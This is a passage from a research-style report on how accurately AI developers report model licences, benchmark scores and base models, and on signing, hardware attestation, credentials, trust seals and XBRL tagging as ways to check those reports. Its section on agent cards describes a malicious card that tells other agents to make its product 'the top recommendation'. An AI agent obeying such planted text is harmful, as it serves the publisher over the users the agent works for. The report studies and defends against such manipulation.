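These cases broadly support the view that people start entering false values in a field once a program rewards them for it. The keywords tag is the clearest example, because the spam came after search engines started using the field. Star ratings, compact policies and app labels were rewarded from early on, so they have no unrewarded period for comparison. But some rewarded fields stay fairly accurate.

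Product prices are one example of a self-reported field that is easy to check. Online shops send Google a feed of their products, and they have a strong reason to understate prices because low prices attract clicks. Google compares the price in the feed with the price on the shop's own page and can reject the product if they differ. A shop that falsified both would disappoint customers when they saw the real price at the checkout. The check requires no investigation and takes almost no effort to repeat.

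However, comparing two copies of a claim isn't enough to show that it's true. Google also requires review markup to match what visitors can see, and a fake review printed on the page meets that requirement. The comparison works better for prices because a price is an offer, so a shop that lists a kettle at €40 makes the listing true by selling it for €40. A fake review stays false however many times it is published. Shops can still cheat on anything the comparison doesn't cover, such as by adding a high delivery charge.

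Google Play generates Android's permission list from a file inside the app. Android won't give the app protected data, such as the phone's location, unless that file asks for permission, so an app won't work properly if its developer leaves out a permission it needs. This keeps the list accurate, but it covers less than the privacy label. It shows what data an app can access, but not whether the app sends that data to an advertiser.

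The description tag, which is similar to the keywords tag, also outlived it. Google sometimes shows the description under a page's link but doesn't use it for ranking, so a misleading description can't move the page up the results, and it is visible to the people it is meant to attract.

In Larkspur-2's record, the licence is most like a price, because a developer that owns the rights makes the entry true by granting the licence. A fingerprint of the model file would be easy to check. But the developer can't make the safety score true by promising it, the gate has nothing to compare it with, and a customer might use the model for months without noticing the score was wrong. The safety score is also the field where a better number is most likely to get the model admitted.

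## Accuracy of what AI developers report

Some fields in an AI model's record are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone who downloads Larkspur-2 can compute the file's fingerprint, count its parameters and compare them with those of Larkspur-1. Checking the safety score requires rerunning the test under the same conditions. Only the developer has records of other facts, such as which documents the model trained on, how much electricity the training used, and how many times the developer ran the test before publishing a score.

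Researchers have concentrated on licences, test scores and base models, where they can compare what developers report with public evidence. They can often show that two sources conflict, but can seldom tell whether the cause is error, omission or gaming.

### Licences

Many developers build on other people's datasets and models, whose terms may limit the licence a developer can grant. Researchers therefore check a developer's licence against the licences of the datasets and models used.

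*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an early audit of this kind, traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use to fine-tune language models. It reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. The person who fills in a site's licence label often didn't create the dataset, so these omissions and errors are probably more often honest mistakes than gaming.

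Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences through to finished software. They took about 9,000 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for programs that used them. They confirmed that each program called the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment, then compared the program's licence with the model's. By their rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms, as did 17.5% of 79,667 links from a dataset to a model. They also tried two other sets of rules for deciding which licences conflict.

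| Link | Jewitt and colleagues' rules | Rules from an earlier study | European Commission's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The 35.5% rate depends mostly on how one treats machine-learning licences, which forbid uses such as surveillance. About 85% of the conflicts between models and applications involved a model with such a licence in an application with a permissive one. Without these cases the rate falls to 5.3%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, so rules that ignore these licences miss real violations. But a program may download the model only when someone runs it, and the program's licence may cover only its author's own code. In that case a permissive label is accurate, although a user who reads only the label won't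 learn about the model's restrictions.

A follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms survived to the application 95.1% of the time, while each type of restrictive licence survived less than 7% of the time.

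One of the models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is labelled Apache-2.0 and lists 21 training datasets. Nine of these have no declared licence, and three require adaptations to carry the same terms. Lawyers still disagree about whether training a model on a dataset counts as adapting it, so the Apache label isn't necessarily wrong. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, is a clearer case of mislabelling, because it circulated under the permissive MIT licence although the copyright holders had granted no such rights.

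Counting chains gives popular models a lot of weight. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, so it alone could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total, even though its developer chose the label only once.

Publishers usually benefit from dropping licence restrictions, since more people can then use what they publish, but carelessness would produce much the same pattern. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no licence file for 93.4% of 6,664 models, although common permissive licences require copies to include their text. Publishers gain almost nothing by leaving that text out, which suggests carelessness.

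The figures that start from a dataset cover only models whose developers list their training data, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face. If a developer leaves that field blank, an auditor can't catch a contradiction.

### Test scores

Outside tests of prominent models have tended to support the developers' figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared its own results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the scores that developers reported for a selection of leading models, and found no significant differences. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also reproduced the score that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V4 model on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the questions.

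In an older case, by contrast, Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to test settings but couldn't identify which ones, because those who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or how much randomness they allowed in the answers.

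Because of the 3-point margin, a rerun could also miss some exaggeration. If the margin is a standard error, a difference has to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant. A developer with a true score of 0.88 could then report 0.93 and still pass a check like Epoch's.

Some reported improvements in small research models have not held when the tests were repeated. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes reruns of models with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME-24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The scores were substantially lower than in the original papers, and the claimed improvements fell within the range of the base model's scores over repeated runs. With 30 problems, one lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points, so a developer who runs the test only once can report a false improvement in good faith.

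Developers also make broad claims that a single score can't settle. The Chinese company Z.ai described its GLM-5.2 model as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI thought it was probably the best coding model available to download at the time. But GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written, whose answers the model could not have seen in training. The lower score may be because GLM-5.2 had trained on questions from public tests, or because CAISI's tasks were different.

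*Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these groups may include no developer scores, so this figure doesn't measure how often developers exaggerate. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, while the outsiders supplied about 17% of them.

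Developers' reports often also include rivals' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 reports on models that anyone can download. Developers copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports in 22 of them, and reran every model under the same conditions in only eight. Even an accurate copied score can make a comparison unfair if the models were tested under different conditions.

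Developers can reasonably reply that two honest runs of the same test often produce different scores. According to Epoch figures reported by The Decoder, changing the software that controls an AI agent moved results on one coding benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic found that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard because its computers enforced memory and processor limits differently. Up to 6% of the tasks failed because of computing errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

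Scores can fail to match even when the testers have nothing to gain. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford, and compared the results answer by answer. On one test, a model had an official score of zero because its recorded answers were blank, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the data had changed order, so the same instructions selected different questions. A mismatch between a developer's score and a rerun is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless someone can rule out causes like these.

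### Choosing which score to publish

Selective reporting is easier to demonstrate than lying, because a researcher can calculate its effect on a score. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, which on Arena's scale is equivalent to winning about 64% of contests instead of half.

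Some of that gain could be real if the variants differ in quality. The researchers therefore entered their own private variants on the live site and found that multiple entries could bring an advantage by chance alone, even when the models were identical.

The same effect could explain Larkspur-2's score. If its runs have a mean score of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.035, the best of eight runs will score about 0.93 on average.

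This is the best evidence of gaming in any of the score studies, though Arena allowed the practice, and private tests also help a company decide which version to release. The score was published without the number of attempts, which is a problem for readers. A leaderboard can count attempts on its own site, but nobody outside the company sees the runs on a developer's own computers.

A milder form of selection involves the wording of the instructions given to the model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. The researchers scored each model with many plausible instructions and found that most developers had reported a score above the median. They call this "prompt hacking" but stress that it need not be intentional, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. If the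 developer also tells users to use that prompt, the score fairly describes the performance they will get.

### Labels for verified scores

Sites that host AI models have started to label where scores come from. In early 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which gathers scores from model pages into public leaderboards (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). Its "verified" badge marks scores from tests run on Hugging Face's own computing service, while its "source" badge means only that the score links to test logs or some outside page.

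Hugging Face lists no badge for self-reported scores, so a program has to infer that a score is the developer's own when it has neither a "verified" nor a "community" badge. However, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Evaluation Cards, describes a badge for scores from the model's author. The guide also says that a model's owner can close other people's submissions or hide results on the model's page, so a buyer might never see an unfavourable rerun of Larkspur-2's evaluation.

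"Verified" means nearly the opposite on the Evaluation Cards site. EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* offers the mark to organisations that submit results through their own Hugging Face accounts, to show that the numbers come "straight from the source". The mark confirms who reported a score, but not that anyone else has tested it. If Larkspur-2's developer submitted its 0.93 this way, the score would be verified on Evaluation Cards but self-reported on the other site. A company that requires a verified score before release has to specify which meaning it wants.

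### Declared and inferred base models

The base-model field on Hugging Face is optional, and the site doesn't check it. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 29.6% of 1.9 million models had a base model listed. But a model's parameters contain evidence of which model it was fine-tuned from, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that identifies a model's parent by comparing a small sample of its parameters with samples from the same positions in known base models. One of its measures is close to 1 for near-copies and close to 0 for unrelated models. On this measure, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. On a benchmark of well-documented models, the tool named the correct parent in all 13 scored cases and matched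 none of 107 unrelated pairs.

These results show the accuracy of the tool, not of the base-model field, because Bin Adil and Aamir chose models whose makers had documented their parentage. The benchmark is also small, so zero mistakes in 107 pairs is compatible with a false-match rate of nearly 3%, which could mean thousands of false accusations on a site with millions of models.

A full audit looks feasible. At about two minutes per model, 100 computers running the tool could in principle scan all 568,496 models with a declared base in about eight days, but nobody seems to have done this. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) includes a similar but much smaller check, of 22 documented parent links. Before using the links as a benchmark, the researchers graded the public evidence for each, giving 15 an A, six a B and one a C. A low grade means the evidence is thin, and the declared parent may still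 be correct.

Other tests can handle harder cases. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that can identify which parts of one model came from another, such as the layers that StripedHyena-7B shares with Mistral-7B. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs only the models' outputs. It checks whether a model agrees with its suspected source more often than with unrelated control models.

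So far, people have mainly used such comparisons in individual disputes. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in June 2024 investigators found that the Llama3-V project was substantially copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. The parameters can be strong evidence of copying, but they can't show whether someone hid the original model or forgot to name it.

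Failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one, because a developer can train a new model on another model's answers (distillation), which leaves no trace that these parameter comparisons can detect. Someone can also hide a parent model from some of the tests by rearranging the parameters.

### Fields without an audit

None of these studies gives an error rate that a buyer could apply to a new record, because they mostly cover models that are popular, well documented or already under suspicion. No study seems to have compared what developers report about training data, training compute or energy use with the developers' own records. Outsiders can't measure the electricity used by a training run after it has ended. Some emissions figures on model cards come from software that estimated them during training, but no study seems to have checked such estimates against metered electricity.

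*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) mentions copyright liability and competitive advantage as reasons developers keep their records private. Security can be another, since a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could be dangerous. These reasons may justify withholding details, but they don't help a buyer trust the summary that the developer does publish.

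Partial disclosure would sometimes be enough. The same paper describes a test of whether one model descends from another, based on the order in which the original model was trained on its documents. A developer could reveal that order for only the Wikipedia articles in the training data, and an outsider could run the test without seeing the rest.

A limitations field is much harder to audit than fingerprints, which a program could recompute for every public file. An auditor who tests a model may well find a weakness missing from its card, but only the developer's records could show whether the developer already knew about it.

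## Signatures, attestations and outside checks

A fingerprint is the easiest part of a model's record to check, and most technical attempts to make the other fields trustworthy start from it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers all of a model's files together. For Larkspur-2, the process would go like this:

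1. A program computes a fingerprint of every file in the model's folder, including the weights (the trained parameters), the settings and the model card.
2. The program lists the files and their fingerprints in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The signing program records the signature in a public log.
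5. Before loading the model, the customer's program recomputes the fingerprints, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

Developers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, a signing system for software. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer logs in through an identity provider, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The developer then publishes the certificate beside the model, with proof that the signature is in Sigstore's log. Customers can use both to verify the signature long after the certificate has expired. The log also lets the developer detect a model that a rogue employee has signed in the company's name, provided someone monitors it.

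The customer has to know whose signature to expect, because a program that accepted any valid signature would also accept a tampered copy of Larkspur-2 that a stranger had signed in their own name. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that their contents are true. If Larkspur-2's developer typed 0.93 in place of 0.39 and then signed the folder, every check would pass, although the developer would find it hard to deny having published the number.

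Signing also only partly solves the problem of an outdated record. After the developer retrained Larkspur-2 in October, the new weights would have failed the check against the old signature, but the developer could have signed them together with the old card. To prevent this, the test result itself has to include the fingerprint of the weights that Northgate tested.

### Adoption of model signing

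Several large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has experimented with signing models automatically at upload, using the uploader's account as the identity (OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025)). The tools are still young. Sigstore labelled the October 2025 version of its signing package "alpha", and Red Hat's *Model Transparency* is a technology preview. There seems to be no count of how many public models are signed.

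Some customers who could check signatures probably don't. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) found that checking a model's signature on download still had to be done manually. KServe, a widely used platform for running models on a company's servers, usually downloads the model after the servers' security checks have finished. Those checks examine only a link to the model, and someone could later point the link at different files. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's downloader check the signature. The delay is not much of an obstacle, since computing fingerprints during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate pass afterwards.

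People who run models on their own computers often load a compressed (quantized) version, usually made by someone else, instead of the signed files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of these compressed files on Hugging Face. None recorded everything an outsider would need to recreate a file from the original weights and confirm that it matched the published one. This was partly inevitable, because the file format has no field for the compiler and settings used.

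Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four of the collections. Using only the information on the cards, they couldn't reproduce any file of the most common type they tested. After they supplied two settings that the cards left out, seven of eight files matched exactly on one standard kind of processor. So most of these files were faithful copies, but the cards didn't include enough information to show it. Whoever compressed the model could sign the result, but the signature would prove only who made the file, not that it came from the developer's weights.

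### Stronger claims

Other signed statements can support more than the origin of a file. They differ mainly in who makes the statement.

| Signed statement | What it can show | Who the consumer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build attestation | which data and settings a tool recorded | whoever controls the tool and its computer |
| Attested evaluation | that a given test on given weights produced this score | the chip maker, the test's author and anyone with access to the machine |
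| Tester's credential | that a named tester stands behind the result | the tester |
| Signed agent card | who published the card | the agent's operator |

The tool that does the work writes the fields in a build attestation. A training program could likewise record the fingerprints of the data it read and the weights it produced, which would rule out typing errors. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes three levels of model signing. The lowest protects the files, the next links a model to the models and data it came from, and the highest adds structured statements that an automated policy can read. OpenSSF's format has an optional section for such statements, but it was not yet supported in June 2025.

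In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) built a tool that records how developers prepare data and train medical models. They demonstrated it on a model that outlines lesions in prostate scans, using data from a collection covering more than 14,300 patients. The tool keeps details of only the final model because storing every training run would take too much space. That is reasonable, but it leaves no record of how many attempts were behind a reported score.

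### Tests inside trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip can then sign a statement of what ran there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls this remote attestation, a proof that the expected program is running even though the person checking can't inspect the machine.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this to test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The developer sends encrypted weights to the protected area, and the tester sends encrypted questions and test code. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the weights, questions and code, and the statement goes into a public log. A customer can later send prompts to a protected area that runs only the tested weights. Each reply comes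 with a signed link to the test result.

Running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the prototype's protected area cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The protected test therefore cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip, which is the usual method. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the unprotected processor with the graphics chip. Memory limits also forced the researchers to compress the model. The compressed model answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly, against 58.9% for the full version on the graphics chip, so a customer who ran the full version would have an attested score for a noticeably different model.

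Newer hardware reduces both problems. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, combined a protected Intel processor with an NVIDIA graphics chip and could attest to training, compression and testing. Their measurements added less than 11% overhead to common operations. They aimed for low overhead compared with the same protected hardware, so the figure probably excludes the overhead of the protection itself.

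All these systems depend on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and on who has physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed by researchers in 2025, that extract secrets through a device fitted between a computer's memory and its sockets, and says that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. This is a serious limitation when the developer owns the machine, because the developer has both physical access and a reason to cheat. Running the test at a cloud company or at the tester's own site would help, though customers would then have to trust that host.

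An attested score can still be the best of many attempts. Larkspur-2's developer could test eight versions in private and submit only the best one to the protected test. Keeping the questions secret would make this private testing much harder, and a log of every official run would reveal repeated attempts. The tester would still have to choose good questions, and customers couldn't inspect them while they stayed secret.

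### Credentials and agent cards

The developer typed "Northgate Testing" into Larkspur-2's record. A verifiable credential would replace this with a statement signed by Northgate, containing the model's fingerprint, the test, the score and the date. The developer could pass the statement on but could not change it without invalidating the signature. The consumer would have to trust Northgate's honesty and competence, and would need Northgate's real public key to check the signature.

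IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft for AI agents, would let holders reveal some claims in a credential and withhold others. This protects privacy, but a developer could use it to show a good safety score and hide a bad one issued by the same tester. A release gate would need to list the required claims and reject any credential that omits one.

Agent cards can also have signatures. Version 1.0 of the Agent2Agent protocol specifies how to create and check them, but signing is optional. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers must turn on signing and checking separately (AG2's *Card Signing*). Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0* that a signature protects the card's contents, and that a client must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. In Ghumare's example, the public key is on the agent's own website. Someone who took over that site could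 replace both the card and the key, and clients might not notice unless they had kept a copy of the old key.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. In the malicious card, the publisher told other agents that its product "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. The publisher could have signed this card, so a valid signature does not show that a card is harmless.

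The researchers also asked nine language models to judge the cards. GPT-5.5, the most accurate overall, flagged 25 of the 28 bad cards but also 14 harmless ones. These verdicts are useful for choosing which cards a person should read, but rejecting cards on these verdicts alone would turn away many honest operators. The reviewers and the models judged only the text, so an agent with a modest, well-written card could still behave badly.

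In *Cartograph* (2026), an operator writes and signs the description of each tool that agents use, and treats the publisher's text only as a hint. This removes the publisher's sales pitch, but the consumer must rely on the operator's understanding of the tool.

### Expiry, revocation and hosted models

A Sigstore certificate is short-lived, but a signature made with it on a 2024 test result can still be valid in 2026. To limit how long the claim applies, the tester has to add an expiry date or a condition such as "until the weights change". A shorter period requires more frequent testing but leaves less time for the claim to become misleading.

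Revocation withdraws a claim early. Northgate might need it if the test questions turned out to be in Larkspur-2's training data. The customer's program has to check a current revocation list, and its rule has to cover what happens when the list is unavailable. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose identifiers for safety hazards, similar to those for software vulnerabilities, so that a card can show which known flaws the developer has fixed. Customers benefit only if they check again after installing the model. Kliukovkin notes that when a model server restarts, KServe may reuse downloaded files without repeating the check.

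Hosted models are harder to verify because the customer has no file to fingerprint. A developer can change the weights, filters or hidden instructions behind the name Larkspur-2 while the customer's program keeps running as before. In a draft standard for attesting to each stage of a model's life, Sharif states that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data.

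Protected hardware could fill part of this gap. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a confidential service on Microsoft's Azure with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, supporting software and system prompt. Customers can verify the policy, but they would still need a test result for the version they are using. Without such hardware, they have to rely on the developer to announce changes, or repeat a small test of their own that may miss important differences.

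### Web trust seals

Most buyers don't have the time or skill to check all this, so they may prefer to look for a certifier's seal. Websites have used seals since the 1990s. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether two of the best-known ones identified safer sites. The study covered about half a million popular websites and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave sites single-use email addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and installed their downloads to look for spyware.

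| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

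Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people who are worst for whoever makes it. For example, people who expect to be ill are keener to buy health insurance, and they cost the insurer more. A seal helps a dubious website much more than a reputable one, and if the certifier barely checks, both can get it equally easily. TRUSTe relied mostly on what sites reported about themselves, collected its fees from them, and had revoked only two certifications in ten years.

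The problem also seems to have grown. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so the good reputation of early members makes the seal valuable to worse sites that join later. A registry of AI models that launched with a few respected developers could attract less trustworthy ones for the same reason.

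The study has some weaknesses. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor penalised spam and adware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't restrict. Sites that want seals also tend to be more complex, which gives them more ways to fail. TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe (2006) replied that it turned away 12% of applicants on average and required every successful applicant to change something. That doesn't contradict Edelman's result, because applicants could improve and still be worse than sites that never applied.

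The evidence that stricter certification works is much weaker. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but its low rate is based on only three bad sites and isn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for its seal was negative, but also not significant. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals, had a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

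### Liability and random inspection

Edelman proposes making certifiers liable when they carelessly approve a bad site. TRUSTe's terms at the time prohibited users from relying on its certifications. Liability would give a certifier a reason to refuse a paying customer, but it could also make certification slow and expensive, or limit it to famous companies. Similar legal claims against auditors and credit-rating agencies have had mixed results.

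Random inspection can also deter developers from reporting false scores. Suppose an inspector retests 5% of certified models each year without warning and detects every false score in that sample. By the deterrence condition, lying would be unprofitable if the penalty were more than 20 times the gain. The penalty would have to be higher if the retests missed some false scores.

A random sample would also provide an error rate, which existing audits of AI records lack. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen models failed, the failure rate for the whole register would probably be between 3% and 9%, and a buyer could decide whether that was acceptable. Developers shouldn't choose the sample or the inspector, because that would recreate TRUSTe's conflict of interest.

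### Effects on the six premises

These methods help most with premise 5, that the record belongs to this artefact and is current. A tester's statement that includes the model's fingerprint and an expiry date largely secures this premise for downloaded files if the customer checks both, but the premise remains mostly unsecured for hosted models.

These checks partly support premise 4, that the value is true. Attested tests make it hard to invent a score, and random inspection makes it risky. Neither can reveal a weakness that the developer knows about but no test covers. Build tools can also help with premise 1 by filling in fields such as the training date, but they can't supply an honest account of the model's limitations.

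A signature does little to establish shared meaning (premise 2), because it preserves the number 0.93 without defining it. An attested evaluation helps more, because the fingerprint of the test code identifies which test ran. Consumers still have to know whether that test measures what their rule assumes.

Signing can make premise 3 harder to meet. Converting a signed record from SPDX to CycloneDX changes its contents, so the original signature no longer matches. The converter can sign the new version, but consumers then have to trust the converter too, or go back to the original file. Premise 6 is still up to the consumer, whose rule for missing values now also has to cover unsigned records.

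## Disclosure required by law

Signatures and inspections mostly help with developers who agree to them. A law can also require disclosure from developers who would rather stay silent. But developers can fill in a required field with a false value, or with a true one in a form that software can't compare. The tagged accounts of US companies are a useful precedent, because regulators and researchers have been counting their faults for more than a decade.

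### Tagged company accounts

In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began phasing in a requirement for companies to tag the figures in their financial statements using XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). Each tag links a figure to a definition in a published list and adds the details a program needs to interpret it, such as that revenue of 5,000 in a table headed "in thousands" means 5 million.

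| Part of the tagged figure | Content |
|---|---|
| Element | Revenues, from the standard US list |
| Company | the filer's SEC number |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Scale | thousands |
| Number as printed | 5,000 |
| Number a program reads | 5,000,000 |

This is more than most AI records give for a test score, where even the unit may be missing.

Four years after the largest companies started tagging, Treasury & Risk (2013) reported that analysts and investors still made little use of the data, and noted complaints about errors and poor comparability. *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*, which seems to date from 2014, reports that the data company Calcbench found a number with the wrong sign in about half of filings, such as a negative that should have been positive. Between 8% and 12% had a scale error, such as 5 in place of 5,000, and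 about 3% had a wrong detail such as the fiscal year. A filing contains many figures, so the share of figures that were wrong would have been much lower.

Errors in basic figures such as assets, revenue and net income fell 76%, from about 4,463 in March 2015 to 1,059 in August 2017, according to one practitioner's count in *Campaign to Improve Disclosure Quality of XBRL-based Public Company Financial Reports* (2017).

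Legal liability probably wasn't the main reason. The SEC at first limited companies' liability for tagging errors, and Treasury & Risk reported that this protection would end in 2013. If Calcbench's figures are from 2014, sign errors were still common after the protection was due to end.

Shared checks are better supported by evidence. In 2015 a committee of companies, filing agents, data providers and academics began publishing free rules that a company can run on its accounts before filing them. XBRL US's *SEC Filers Decreased Errors by 64 Percent* (2016) reports that errors covered by the first set of rules fell by 64% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016. They fell by 70% at the largest companies and 60% at smaller ones. XBRL US runs the committee, so it was evaluating its own work, and there was no comparison group. But companies could use the rules to see exactly which figures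 looked wrong while they could still correct them, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give them that information.

In June 2018 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring companies to put the tags inside the financial statements, partly to reduce errors, according to Thomson Reuters. Its filing system warns companies about some problems, such as outdated tags, but some mistakes keep recurring. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* lists reminders about scaling in 2016 and 2019, and about dates in 2018 and 2022. Some dates were wrong because companies reused the previous period's filing without updating them, according to XBRL International's *SEC staff flag dating woes*. Larkspur-2's developer made much the same mistake by uploading a new model with the old record.

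Some companies leave figures untagged. XBRL International's *Data-quality corner* describes this as one of the most common faults the SEC raises in its letters to individual companies about tagging.

The remaining errors may do little harm to investors. Foshag (2025) compared annual reports that broke the committee's rules with those that didn't, and found no evidence that errors made share prices less efficient or gave some investors an information advantage. Foshag attributes this mainly to the errors being only weakly linked to serious loss of precision, and less to investors ignoring the data. Investors also have the full accounts and many other sources, whereas a release gate may depend on a single number.

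Disclosure through XBRL was also easier than AI disclosure, because auditors had already checked the annual accounts that companies were tagging and accounting rules defined most of the terms. A developer reporting a safety score usually has neither an audited figure nor a standard definition to work from.

### Custom tags

The SEC's rule lets a company create its own tag "if and only if" no appropriate standard tag exists. This exception is necessary because companies have unusual items, but it also means a company can tag every figure and pass the basic technical checks while producing data that programs can't compare with other companies' figures.

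The SEC gives the example of banks, which report how much they have set aside for expected credit losses. The standard list has an element for the total. If one bank uses it and another invents a tag for the same total, a program looking for the standard element will find only the first bank's figure, though a person reading the two income statements would see both.

According to the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) and XBRL US (2025), the average share of custom tags in annual reports has hardly changed.

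| Year | Custom tags |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 18% |
| 2018 | 18% |
| 2019 | 17% |
| 2020 | 19% to 21%, depending on the category of company |
| 2023 | 18% |
| 2024 | 17% |

Custom tag rates fell for most categories of company between 2015 and 2017, according to the SEC's *Trend Analysis on Custom Tag Rates in XBRL Exhibits*. They then levelled off, over roughly the same period in which shared checks reduced errors. One reason for the difference may be that a program can spot a suspicious minus sign more easily than it can judge whether a standard tag would have fitted. In 2021 the SEC changed its description of the tags it counts, so small differences in the rates across that date mean little.

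One of the committee's rules reports an error if a custom tag has the same name as a tag on the standard list, ignoring capitalization (XBRL US). This catches a copied name but would miss a synonym.

Companies use custom tags more in footnotes than in the main financial statements. Among companies using international accounting standards, custom tags made up 19% of tags in the main statements in 2019 and 42% once footnotes were included (XBRL US, 2020). AI disclosures would probably show the same pattern, with standard tags for the licence and release date and custom tags for limitations and safety tests.

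### AI duties in December 2026

Most of the new AI laws require documents rather than data.

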